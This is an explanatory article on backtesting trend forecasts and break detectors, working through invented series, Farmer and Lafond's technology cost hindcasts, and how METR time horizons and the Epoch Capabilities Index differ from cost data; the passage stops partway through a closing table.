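# Backtesting Trend Extrapolation and Trend-Break Detection on Historical Technology Data

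## What does it mean to backtest a trend forecast or a break detector?

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by extending its past rate of change. The best-known case is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) now extrapolate the test results of successive models in the same way. Trend-break detection means deciding whether a series' rate of change has shifted lastingly or only fluctuated temporarily.

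A backtest, or hindcast, measures how often a forecasting method would have been wrong in the past, which a trend line on a chart doesn't show. The tester picks a past date (the forecast origin), hides all later data, runs the method on the rest and compares the result with what then happened. The time from the origin to the date being forecast is the forecast horizon. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran this test on the costs of 53 technologies. A break detector can be tested the same way, except that it outputs an alarm or no alarm instead of a number.

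### Logarithmic scales, slope and doubling time

Here is an invented technology score over ten years.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 8 | 18 | 32 | 128 | 512 | 2,195 | 8,192 |
| Doublings since year 1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.1 | 13.0 |

On a linear axis tall enough for year 10, the score of year 6 sits at 0.4% of the height, so the first six years look almost flat. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 4,000 to 8,000. The bottom row of the table gives the scores as base-2 logarithms, where one unit is one doubling. It shows the early growth and the change of pace, from about one doubling a year up to year 6 to about two a year afterwards.

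Growth by a constant percentage makes a straight line on such an axis. The slope of the line is the drift, the average yearly change of the logarithm. Most papers use natural logarithms, and there a drift of *b* per year converts into a doubling time *T* (in years) like this:

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{b} \approx \frac{0.693}{b}, \qquad b \approx \frac{0.693}{T}$$

When costs fall, the drift is negative and *T* is a halving time. Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.50 a year for the cost of transistors, which halves the cost every 1.4 years, and −0.10 for solar modules, which halves it about every seven. For AI, METR (2026), an organisation that tests how much AI models can do unaided, publishes a "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This is unrelated to the forecast horizon. METR estimates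 that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, which is 1.86 doublings a year, or annual growth by a factor of 3.6.

Slope and doubling time are reciprocals, so a doubling time that is 20% shorter means a slope that is 25% steeper.

### Why a good fit says little about the forecast

A straight line fitted to the first six points of the invented series accounts for 99.7% of their variation and is never off by more than 0.15 of a doubling, or about 11%. Extended to year 10, the line gives 9.1 doublings. The actual value was 13.0, so the forecast was too low by a factor of nearly fifteen.

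This could not be seen from the quality of the fit, because fit measures only how closely a line passes through the points used to draw it. More flexible curves make the problem worse, since a curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every past point and still go anywhere afterwards. Farmer and Lafond prefer hindcasting for this reason, and they note that several studies found error bars too narrow when forecasters derived them from how far past points fell from the fitted curve.

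Inoue and Kilian (2002) dissent in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*. They show that when there is nothing to predict, tests on the fitted data and tests on held-back data are equally reliable, provided the analyst uses the right critical values. This supports careful significance testing on the fitted data, but it does not justify judging a forecast by how closely the line fits past data. It also does not show how large the forecast errors will be, which is what a planner needs to know.

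### An expanding and a rolling window, worked through

The error of a single forecast from one origin may reflect whatever was peculiar about those years. The usual remedy is to move the origin forward step by step and forecast again each time. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes two ways to set the estimation window, which is the past data used for each forecast. An expanding window always starts at the first observation and grows with each step, while a rolling window keeps a fixed length and drops its oldest observation each time.

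Take the invented series, a forecast horizon of two years and a very simple method: measure the drift over the window and extend it from the latest value. Farmer and Lafond use the same rule, with a rolling window of the five most recent yearly changes. Only the two ends of the window matter, since everything in between cancels out:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\text{last value} - \text{first value}}{\text{number of yearly changes}}$$

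A forecast made in year 7 for year 9 can use either window. The expanding window covers years 1 to 7, in which the series rose by 7.0 doublings in six years, or 1.17 a year. Continuing at that pace for two more years gives a forecast of 9.3. A rolling window of three changes covers only years 4 to 7, in which the series rose by 4.0 doublings in three years, or 1.33 a year, and gives a forecast of 9.7. The actual value in year 9 was 11.1. The table shows the same calculation for every possible origin from year 4, in doublings, with the size of each miss in brackets.

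| Origin | Year forecast | Outcome | Expanding window | Rolling window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5.0 | 5.0 (0.0) | 5.0 (0.0) |
| 5 | 7 | 7.0 | 6.3 (0.7) | 6.3 (0.7) |
| 6 | 8 | 9.0 | 7.0 (2.0) | 7.1 (1.9) |
| 7 | 9 | 11.1 | 9.3 (1.8) | 9.7 (1.4) |
| 8 | 10 | 13.0 | 11.6 (1.4) | 12.2 (0.8) |

The average miss is 1.2 doublings (a factor of 2.3) for the expanding window and 1.0 doubling (a factor of two) for the rolling window. Hewamalage and colleagues insist on comparing forecasts with the simplest benchmark, a forecast that nothing will change. Here that benchmark misses by 3.4 doublings on average, so both versions have some value.

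The rolling window was more accurate because it dropped the slow years sooner. If the series had gone back to one doubling a year after year 8, it would have reached 11.0 in year 10, and the rolling window would have missed by 1.2 doublings, compared with 0.6 for the expanding window. Dropping old data sooner therefore helps only when the change in trend is real. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) reports that most practitioners prefer the expanding window for short series because it uses the whole history.

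The five forecasts also provide less evidence than five independent tests would, because all four misses in the table come from one event, the change of pace after year 6. Farmer and Lafond warn of this overlap in their own data, where forecasts from neighbouring origins share most of their past and much of their future, so their errors are correlated.

### A break, a jump and a run of luck

A trend break is a lasting change of slope, while a level jump is a one-time step after which the old slope may continue. Both can look at first like an ordinary run of good years. The three invented series below, again measured in doublings, are identical through year 7.

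| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend break | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| Level jump | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Luck | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 9.0 |

Three series each grow by 1.0 doublings a year for four years, then by 1.5 a year for two. An observer in year 7 can't use any statistic to distinguish them, because their numbers are the same. After that, the first series keeps growing at the faster pace. The second, a level jump, returns to one doubling a year but stays one doubling above the old trend line. The third, whose faster growth was due to chance, falls back to the old line.

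Whether luck sinks back at all depends on the kind of noise. If each year's disturbance is an error of measurement around a fixed line, it vanishes the next year. Farmer and Lafond argue that technology costs behave more like a random walk with drift,

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

where *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* the drift and *n* a random shock that later years never undo. In such a series a lucky spell leaves the same trace as a level jump, and only its size can make an observer suspicious. The yardstick for size is volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly changes around the drift. Suppose it is 0.3 of a doubling. Two successive years that together bring one doubling too many then lie 2.4 standard deviations out, which chance produces in about one pair of years in 110. That sounds conclusive until someone searches fifty ten-year series, which contain 400 such pairs.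 Three or four will qualify by luck alone.

Telling the break from the jump takes time. The gap between the two series grows by 0.5 a year, while the accumulated random shocks grow only with the square root of time, reaching 0.3 after one year, 0.42 after two and 0.52 after three. Even an observer who already knows both candidate slopes has to wait until year 9, two years after the suspicious spell, for the gap to exceed twice the accumulated noise.

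### Four scores for a detector

Suppose a tester runs a detector on 100 past series, 50 of which contain a real break. The detector reports 40 of the breaks within two years and raises an alarm in five of the 50 break-free series. Its hit rate is 40/50, or 80%, and its false-alarm rate is 5/50, or 10%. *SAFE* (2018), a paper on forecasting unstable series, uses these two formulas. *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection* (2025) divides false alarms by all the test cases, which would make the false-alarm rate in this example 5/100, or 5%, so published rates are directly comparable only if they use the same denominator.

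The third score is detection delay, the time from the real break to the alarm. *CHASM* (2026), which covers detectors that read data as they arrive, pairs the average delay with the average number of observations before a false alarm. Counting observations before a false alarm suits someone who keeps watching one series, because false alarms become more likely with repeated looks. A rule with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each independent look has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm in 20 quarterly looks.

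The maximum delay a tester allows also determines what counts as a hit. If the break came in year 6 and the alarm in year 9, a tester who allows four years records a hit with a three-year delay, while one who allows only two records a missed break and a false alarm. *Time Series Change Point Detection with Gaussian Processes* (2026) counts alarms as correct inside a window around the true change and false outside it. Van den Burg and Williams (2020), in *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, allow a margin of five observations, which would be five years on a yearly technology series.

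Persistence, the fourth score, is the share of the detected change in slope that remains in the data after the alarm. Suppose a detector raises an alarm in year 7 of each of the three series above, reporting that the slope has risen from 1.0 to 1.5. In years 8 to 10, the series with the trend break has a slope of 1.5, so its persistence is 100%. The series with the level jump has a slope of 1.0, so its persistence is zero. The lucky series rises by only 2.0 over those three years, a slope of about 0.67, which is below the original 1.0, so its persistence is −67%.

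Each score is easy to win on its own:

- A detector that sounds at every look catches every break with no delay, and its false-alarm rate is 100%.
- A detector that never sounds has no false alarms and no hits.
- Testers can average the delay only over the breaks a detector found. One that catches the two most violent breaks out of ten within a month, and misses eight, looks faster than one that finds all ten in five months.
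- High persistence comes cheaply to a detector that waits ten years before it reports anything.

Moving the alarm threshold improves some scores and worsens others, so *A novel changepoint detection algorithm* (2008) first fixes the probability of a false alarm and then compares delays. The hit rate is simple to compute in simulations, because the programmer put the breaks in, but in real history somebody has to decide which breaks were real. Van den Burg and Williams had five people mark each of 37 series, and hid the dates, values and names of the series so that nobody could mark the 2008 financial crisis from memory. Testers can measure persistence from later data without such a panel.

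### How the future leaks into a backtest

A backtest is valid only if nothing from after the origin influences the forecast or the alarm. Breaking this rule is called leakage, and some of it is due to carelessness. If we smooth the first invented series by averaging each year with its two neighbours, the change from year 5 to year 6 becomes 1.3 instead of 0.8. A forecaster in year 6 then sees an acceleration that has not happened yet, because the average for year 6 includes year 7. Hewamalage and colleagues list smoothing and rescaling a whole series before splitting it into training and test data as common causes of leakage. Random splitting is another, since it puts later years into the training data. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) tested a type of neural network and found that, under one such splitting scheme, leakage shifted the measured error by more than 20% in some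 settings.

Revised data are harder to avoid. Croushore and Stark (2000), in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank*, collected American economic statistics as they stood at each past date, and they call each snapshot a vintage. Growth in the first quarter of 1977 was 5.2% in the first vintage, 9.6% after a revision in late 1980 and 5.0% by 2000. A backtest of a 1977 forecast that uses today's figures therefore relies on data that did not exist in 1977. Stark and Croushore (2002), in *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, found that using revised data can make forecast errors look deceptively small.

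AI data are revised in the same way, only faster. In January 2026 METR re-estimated its time horizons on a larger set of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which made the slope 26% steeper without any new models. Two months later METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and those for older models by less, which flattened the slope again. Backtesting a detector on the current table would therefore use estimates that were not available in 2025.

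A backtest can also mislead when the analyst chooses the method after seeing the results. The rolling window above used three yearly changes and missed by 1.0 doubling on average, while a window of one change would have missed by only 0.6. But an analyst who tries every length and reports only the best is using the knowledge that this series broke once and then ran smoothly, which the forecast was supposed to find out. Inoue and Rossi, in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, treat repeated tests over many windows as a form of data snooping. Analysts can avoid this if they make such choices beforehand, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did when it named six months as its main forecast horizon before comparing curves. Even Farmer and Lafond have this problem to a small degree, because they set one parameter, for how strongly successive shocks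 resemble each other, to match the forecast errors they were explaining. They reply that it is one number estimated from more than 6,000 forecasts. That is a fair reply, though the forecasts overlap so much that they amount to far fewer independent trials.

The last leak is in the choice of series. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount over the full record. Nuclear electricity and crude oil were among the 13 they dropped. Someone forecasting from the early years of those records could not have known which technologies would pass, so the test describes trends only in technologies already known to have improved. The problem is worse for break detectors, because people remember a series for its dramatic turn. Van den Burg and Williams complain that authors test new detectors on a few much-reused series and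 then explain why each alarm matches a known event. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires series without a dramatic turn, and few of those were kept.

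## Which historical series can be used, and how far do they resemble AI data?

The largest ready-made collection of test series is the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. Béla Nagy and collaborators built it from published cost histories, including technologies mainly because data on them were available. Farmer and Lafond took most of their series from it, added a few from elsewhere and removed near-duplicates, leaving 66 technologies. They then kept only the 53 whose costs fell significantly in a one-sided test at the 10% level, which removed technologies unevenly across sectors.

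| Sector | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (including metals) | 43 | 39 |
| Energy | 10 | 4 |
| Hardware | 4 | 4 |
| Consumer goods | 4 | 3 |
| Food | 4 | 2 |
| Genomics | 1 | 1 |

One of the four hardware series is for laser diodes, so only three of the 53 series concern computing. The chemical data stop abruptly because they come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Most series are short, with a median of 15 yearly values. They range from 8 values for sorbitol, a sweetener, to 79 for American milk.

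Long series also yield far more forecasts than short ones. With a window of five yearly changes and no limit on the forecast horizon, a series of *T* years allows (*T* − 6)(*T* − 5)/2 forecasts. Farmer and Lafond forecast up to 20 years ahead and get 6,391 forecasts. The lengths of their series imply that chemicals supply 42% of these, milk alone 20%, and the three computing series together 15%. Results pooled over the whole database therefore mostly reflect series other than computing.

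### The long computing series

The three computing series track the cost of a transistor, of DRAM (a computer's working memory) and of hard disk storage.

| Series | Years of data | Drift per year | Halving time | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 1.4 years | 0.24 |
| DRAM | 37 | −0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.38 |
| Hard disks | 20 | −0.58 | 1.2 years | 0.32 |

Farmer and Lafond list a 2006 publication by Moore among the works behind the database, but they do not say which work supplied which series. They point out that disk performance depends on different physics from transistor density. This makes the disk series a separate test, but only partly, because computers need both disks and transistors and the two industries grew together.

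Other researchers have compiled longer records. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) follows the cost of a standard amount of computation from hand calculation to modern machines. Koh and Magee (2006) grouped information technology by function (storing, transmitting and processing information) so that a series could continue when one device replaced another. Farmer and Lafond cite Nordhaus as evidence that computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may hold only for 50 years or less at a time. Since 1993, the TOP500 list has recorded twice a year how fast the 500 fastest supercomputers solve a standard linear algebra problem. The top entry resembles AI data more than any cost series does, because it is a performance record that rises when someone builds a bigger machine.

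### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The simplest AI series is a single benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which each new model gets a score from 0 to 100%. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That period is too short for a backtest that needs six yearly values before its first forecast.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Their method became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It rests on a single equation:

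$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and the slope *α* sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The sigmoid σ, an S-shaped function, keeps the predicted score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

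A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible pairings had no score. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on a common scale. The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places the rest relative to them.

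Because model capabilities and benchmark difficulties are estimated together, new data can change old values. The fit now uses 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's ECI may shift slightly even when its own scores have not changed. Suppose a new benchmark with a slope of 0.21 gets an initial difficulty of 150. A score of 20% then implies a capability of 143.4. Ho and colleagues suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, because few models have done well on them yet. If later results lower the difficulty to 147, the same score implies a capability of only 140.4. The model's other scores would dampen the change, but the newest models could still look too strong at first, and these models matter most for detecting an acceleration. A fair backtest therefore has to refit the whole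 index at each origin.

### The METR time horizon

METR begins with people instead of scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, describes how experts worked through software tasks against the clock. Models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR fits a curve to every model separately:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

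Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *β* sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The predicted success rate is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the time horizon. The equation has the same form as the ECI's, with log *h* as the capability and log *t* as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR bases difficulty on human working time, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores. METR's time horizons are among the 59 inputs to the ECI, so the two series are not independent evidence.

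The time people need for a task is only a rough measure of its difficulty for AI. In the January 2026 version of METR's suite, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the others. By METR's analysis, about 80% of such estimates lie within a factor of four of the true length. Difficulty may also rise unevenly with human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's time horizons rise from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude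 3.7 Sonnet. Much of that increase falls in the range where difficulty barely rose, and steady improvement there would look like an acceleration.

At the top of the range, the results depend on very few tasks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, because the better record on easy tasks allowed a steeper curve. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut it to about 7 hours. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next round of evaluations that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The updated suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's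 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The new tasks allow METR to measure longer time horizons, but they also change how the series is measured again.

### What goes wrong when a backtest moves from costs to AI

The first difference is timing. Many of the cost figures are yearly averages, and averaging hides noise. In a pure random walk, it removes a third of the variance of the yearly changes and gives neighbouring changes a correlation of about 0.25. An AI score is a single measurement of one model, released on an irregular date. A detector tuned to yearly averages will therefore allow for too little noise and give too many false alarms on AI data. Yearly data will also overstate detection delays for AI, because several important models may appear between one yearly value and the next.

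The releases are also an incomplete sample. METR skips some models for lack of capacity. Its evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, so a backtest that dates each result by the model's release makes detection look faster than it could have been. Developers also leave some models unreleased. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to its inclusion of unreleased models.

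Unlike costs, which can keep halving, benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%. A hypothetical benchmark could have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.21, with the best model gaining exactly 10 points of capability a year.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
| Score | 1.5% | 11% | 50% | 89% | 98.5% |

Capability rises at a constant rate, but the score gains 9 percentage points in the first year, 39 in each of the next two and 9 in the last. A detector applied to the raw scores would find an acceleration and then a slowdown, both false. A logarithmic axis, which suits cost data, doesn't help, because it shows growth slowing throughout. Inverting the sigmoid, as the ECI in effect does, restores the straight line but magnifies small errors near the ceiling. On this benchmark, going from 98% to 99% counts as 3.3 points of capability,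 compared with 0.2 for going from 50% to 51%. A few faulty questions can therefore greatly change the capability estimate for a high-scoring model. Epoch AI reports error rates of 40% or more for the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and rescales those scores to compensate.

Many AI trend lines also contain only records. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) includes a model only if its time horizon exceeded every earlier one. Unlike the cost of nuclear electricity, which went back up, a record cannot reverse. Keeping only records also favors models that scored too high by luck. If all the models released in a year are equally able and their measurement errors are independent, the best of three will score on average 0.85 standard deviations too high, and the best of ten 1.54. More releases would thus push up the record even if the models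 did not improve. The true effect is smaller for METR, because its models all take largely the same tasks and so share much of their error. Still, testing a detector on cost data does not show how it handles this source of false accelerations. The detector will also tend to be late in finding real slowdowns, because they show up in a record series only as a wait for the next record.

Quality changes affect both the cost data and the AI data. Television sets change from one decade to the next, and cleaner or safer electricity costs more to generate. Farmer and Lafond could not correct for this, and they expect that better units would have made their forecasts more accurate. If so, their errors are larger than a series with a constant unit would give. AI series also lack a constant unit. Their tasks change in batches, and developers can train towards particular benchmarks, which Epoch AI acknowledges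 may inflate some models' values. A new batch of tasks can bend a trend at a single date, whereas gradual product changes blur it, so false-alarm rates measured on cost data will be too low for AI.

Survivorship bias makes trends look more reliable than they were. The cost data omit the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped, as well as any whose history nobody thought worth keeping. AI benchmarks are selected differently. Epoch AI looks for ones that are widely used and not yet saturated, which favours tests on which models still have room to improve. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models for its January 2026 suite, partly because some were no longer available or had never been near the frontier. Backtests on either kind of data will contain too few stalled trends, and so will understate both extrapolation errors and the number of slowdowns a detector must catch.

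AI also improves faster than any technology in the database. METR's doubling time of 196 days is equivalent to a drift of 1.29 a year in natural logarithms, against 0.84 for DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53 technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies also fluctuate more, with volatility rising by roughly 0.76 for each unit of drift. If that relation held so far outside their data, the time horizon would deviate from its trend by a factor of about 2.7 in a typical year, and error bars based on chemicals would be far too narrow. Break detection, however, depends on volatility relative to drift, because a doubling of pace is easier to detect when the old pace was already large compared with the noise. By their fitted line, a chemical whose cost falls by 7% a year has a volatility about equal to its drift, while for transistors the volatility is only half the drift. If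 AI resembles transistors in this respect, hit rates measured on the whole database will be lower than the hit rate for AI.

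## How large have the errors of simple trend extrapolation been?

Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for how large the errors of a simple trend forecast should be, then tested it against thousands of hindcasts. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They needed an extra assumption to make the formula match, and that assumption is the weakest part of their result.

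### A fixed line or a random walk

Forecasters can extend a trend in two ways. The usual one is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of all past costs and read the forecast off the line. This treats every deviation from the line as temporary:

$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t$$

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the drift, and *e* is the deviation in year *t*, which has no effect on later years. The other way, which Farmer and Lafond use, extends the drift from the latest value and suits a random walk with drift. Written out from the first year, the random walk is

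$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + \sum_{i=1}^{t} n_i$$

Only the last term differs. It contains every shock since the series began, so a cost that has moved off its earlier trend line has no tendency to return to it.

Suppose a technology's cost has been falling by about 10% a year and is now 30% above its trend line. A forecaster who expects the cost to return to the line by next year predicts a fall of 30%, which includes the usual annual decline, while one who assumes a random walk predicts only the usual 10%.

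Statistical tests can't reliably distinguish a random walk from a fixed trend line in series this short, so Farmer and Lafond judged the two by their forecasts. The random walk gave smaller errors on average, especially at short horizons. It also gives more believable error bars, because a fixed line whose position and slope are known exactly would make a forecast for 20 years ahead as certain as one for next year.

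### Where the error comes from

Suppose the forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and forecasts *τ* years ahead. The forecast is the latest value plus *τ* times the estimated drift $\hat\mu$. The outcome is the latest value plus *τ* times the true drift, plus all the shocks that arrive in between. Subtracting one from the other leaves two terms:

$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i$$

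The second term is the sum of *τ* independent shocks. If each has variance *K*², where *K* is the volatility, the sum has variance *τK*². The first term comes from misestimating the drift. An average of *m* changes has variance *K*²/*m*, and multiplying the mistake by *τ* years multiplies its variance by *τ*². The shocks in the estimation window are independent of those still to come, so the two variances add up:

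$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathcal{E}) = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The table gives the typical error (one standard deviation) as a multiple of the volatility, and the share of the variance that comes from error in estimating the drift.

| Forecast horizon | Typical error, 5 changes | Share from drift | Typical error, 16 changes | Share from drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 17% | 1.0 | 6% |
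| 5 years | 3.2 | 50% | 2.6 | 24% |
| 10 years | 5.5 | 67% | 4.0 | 38% |
| 20 years | 10.0 | 80% | 6.7 | 56% |

Future shocks and error in the estimated slope contribute equally when the horizon is as long as the window. At much shorter horizons, future shocks dominate and the forecast error grows roughly with the square root of time. At much longer horizons, it grows nearly in proportion to time because the forecast extends a wrong slope.

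### Putting 53 technologies on one scale

With a window of five yearly changes, the 53 technologies allow 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 reach at most 20 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond call the 20-year limit somewhat arbitrary, and including horizons of up to 73 years did not change the results significantly. The limit reduces the long American milk series from a third of all forecasts to a fifth.

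The amount of evidence falls quickly as the forecast horizon lengthens. The series are long enough to give 684 forecasts for one year ahead, from all 53 technologies, and 228 for 12 years ahead, from 20 technologies. For 20 years ahead they give only 121, from nine technologies, and 54 of those forecasts are for milk.

Raw errors from different technologies are not comparable. Suppose a five-year forecast is wrong by 0.38 in natural logarithms, or a factor of about 1.5. For transistors, with a volatility of 0.24, the formula gives a typical five-year error of 0.76, so this miss is only half the usual size. For a chemical with a volatility of 0.06, the typical error is 0.19, and the same miss is twice the usual size. Dividing each error by its expected size puts all technologies and all horizons on one scale:

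$$\epsilon = \frac{\mathcal{E}}{\hat K\sqrt{\tau + \tau^2/m}}$$

If the model is right, these rescaled errors should all follow the same Student distribution, with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom. They would follow a normal distribution if the volatility were known, but the forecaster has to estimate it from the same five changes. When those changes happen to vary unusually little, the estimate $\hat K$ is too small and the rescaled error too large, so extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution. With five changes, 5% of the rescaled errors should lie more than 2.8 units from zero, compared with 2.0 units for a normal distribution.

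The test requires pooling because a single series of 15 values is too short to show whether error bars are right. Pooling assumes that all technologies follow the same kind of random process and differ only in drift and volatility, which Farmer and Lafond call a bold assumption.

### Errors twice as large as predicted

The squared errors were about twice as large as this model predicts, which makes a typical error about 1.4 times as large. To check whether chance could explain the gap, Farmer and Lafond simulated many data sets with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real one and ran the same hindcasts on them. This method accounts for the overlap between forecasts, which a textbook significance test would ignore. The measured errors were far outside the simulated range.

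Their remedy is to let part of each year's shock carry over into the next year:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

The shocks *v* are independent, and the autocorrelation parameter *θ* sets how much of last year's shock returns. If *θ* is 0.63, a shock that raises the cost by 10% this year raises it by roughly another 6% next year. Good and bad years then come in runs, and their effects cancel out less often. The forecaster still makes the same forecast, but the error variance becomes

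$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathcal{E}) = K^2\,\frac{(1+\theta)^2 A - 2\theta\,(1 + A/m)}{1+\theta^2}$$

Here *A* is short for *τ* + *τ*²/*m*, the expression from the model without autocorrelation.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler version for long windows and horizons, which multiplies the old variance by (1 + *θ*)²/(1 + *θ*²). For a *θ* of 0.63 this factor is 1.9, which closes the gap almost exactly.

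That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to produce it. They simulated 3,000 data sets for each candidate value, compared the simulated squared errors with the real ones at each horizon from 1 to 20 years, and kept the value that brought the average ratio closest to one. When they instead estimated *θ* from each technology's yearly changes, left out eight series with implausible estimates and averaged the rest, they got only 0.25. The parameter does seem to be positive, since 35 of the 45 remaining estimates were, but a *θ* of 0.25 multiplies the variance by only about 1.5.

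Yearly averaging could account for the lower figure of 0.25, because it creates a correlation of about 0.25 between neighbouring changes, which corresponds to a *θ* of 0.27. So most of the autocorrelation visible in the individual series may come from how people recorded costs. This does not explain the further increase from 0.25 to 0.63.

The test is not entirely circular, even though *θ* was chosen to match the average error, because a single value could have fitted the average and still been wrong at most horizons. The predicted errors stayed close to the measured ones from 3 to 20 years. At one and two years, the measured errors were visibly larger than predicted, though just within the range that chance allows. The shape of the pooled distribution also agreed with the prediction. Of 10,000 data sets simulated with a *θ* of 0.63, between 16% and 21% lay further from the Student distribution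 than the real data did, depending on the distance measure, compared with at most about 1% when *θ* was 0.25.

Lafond and colleagues later repeated the exercise on 51 of the technologies, using a related model that forecasts cost from cumulative production. Matching the errors suggested a parameter of about 0.4, but the value changed with the window and with the longest horizon allowed. A true constant would not change like this, and they read the instability as a sign that the process was not stationary or that the model was wrong in some respect. They also acknowledge that one purpose of the autocorrelated noise is to raise the theoretical errors to match the observed ones. To forecast solar module prices, they went back to averages of the directly estimated values, 0.23 for the purely time-based model. Using 0.23 makes long-range error bars about 13% narrower than 0.63 would.

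Farmer and Lafond also tested whether rare, very large shocks could explain the excess error. In simulations, such shocks increased the errors mainly at short horizons, whereas the real excess persisted at long ones. Adjusting the forecasts for autocorrelation reduced the squared error by only a few percent, even one year ahead. The value 0.63 is best treated as an empirical safety factor for error bars rather than as a known property of technological progress.

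### What the errors mean in prices

With this safety factor, the formula gives the size of error to expect for a particular technology. The table applies the formula to forecasts ten years ahead from 16 yearly changes, using the drifts and volatilities that Lafond and colleagues list. The last column divides the typical error by the yearly drift to express the error in years of normal progress.

| Technology | Expected fall in cost | Typical error | Years of progress |
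|---|---|---|---|
| Primary aluminium | 1.2-fold | factor of 1.5 | 20 |
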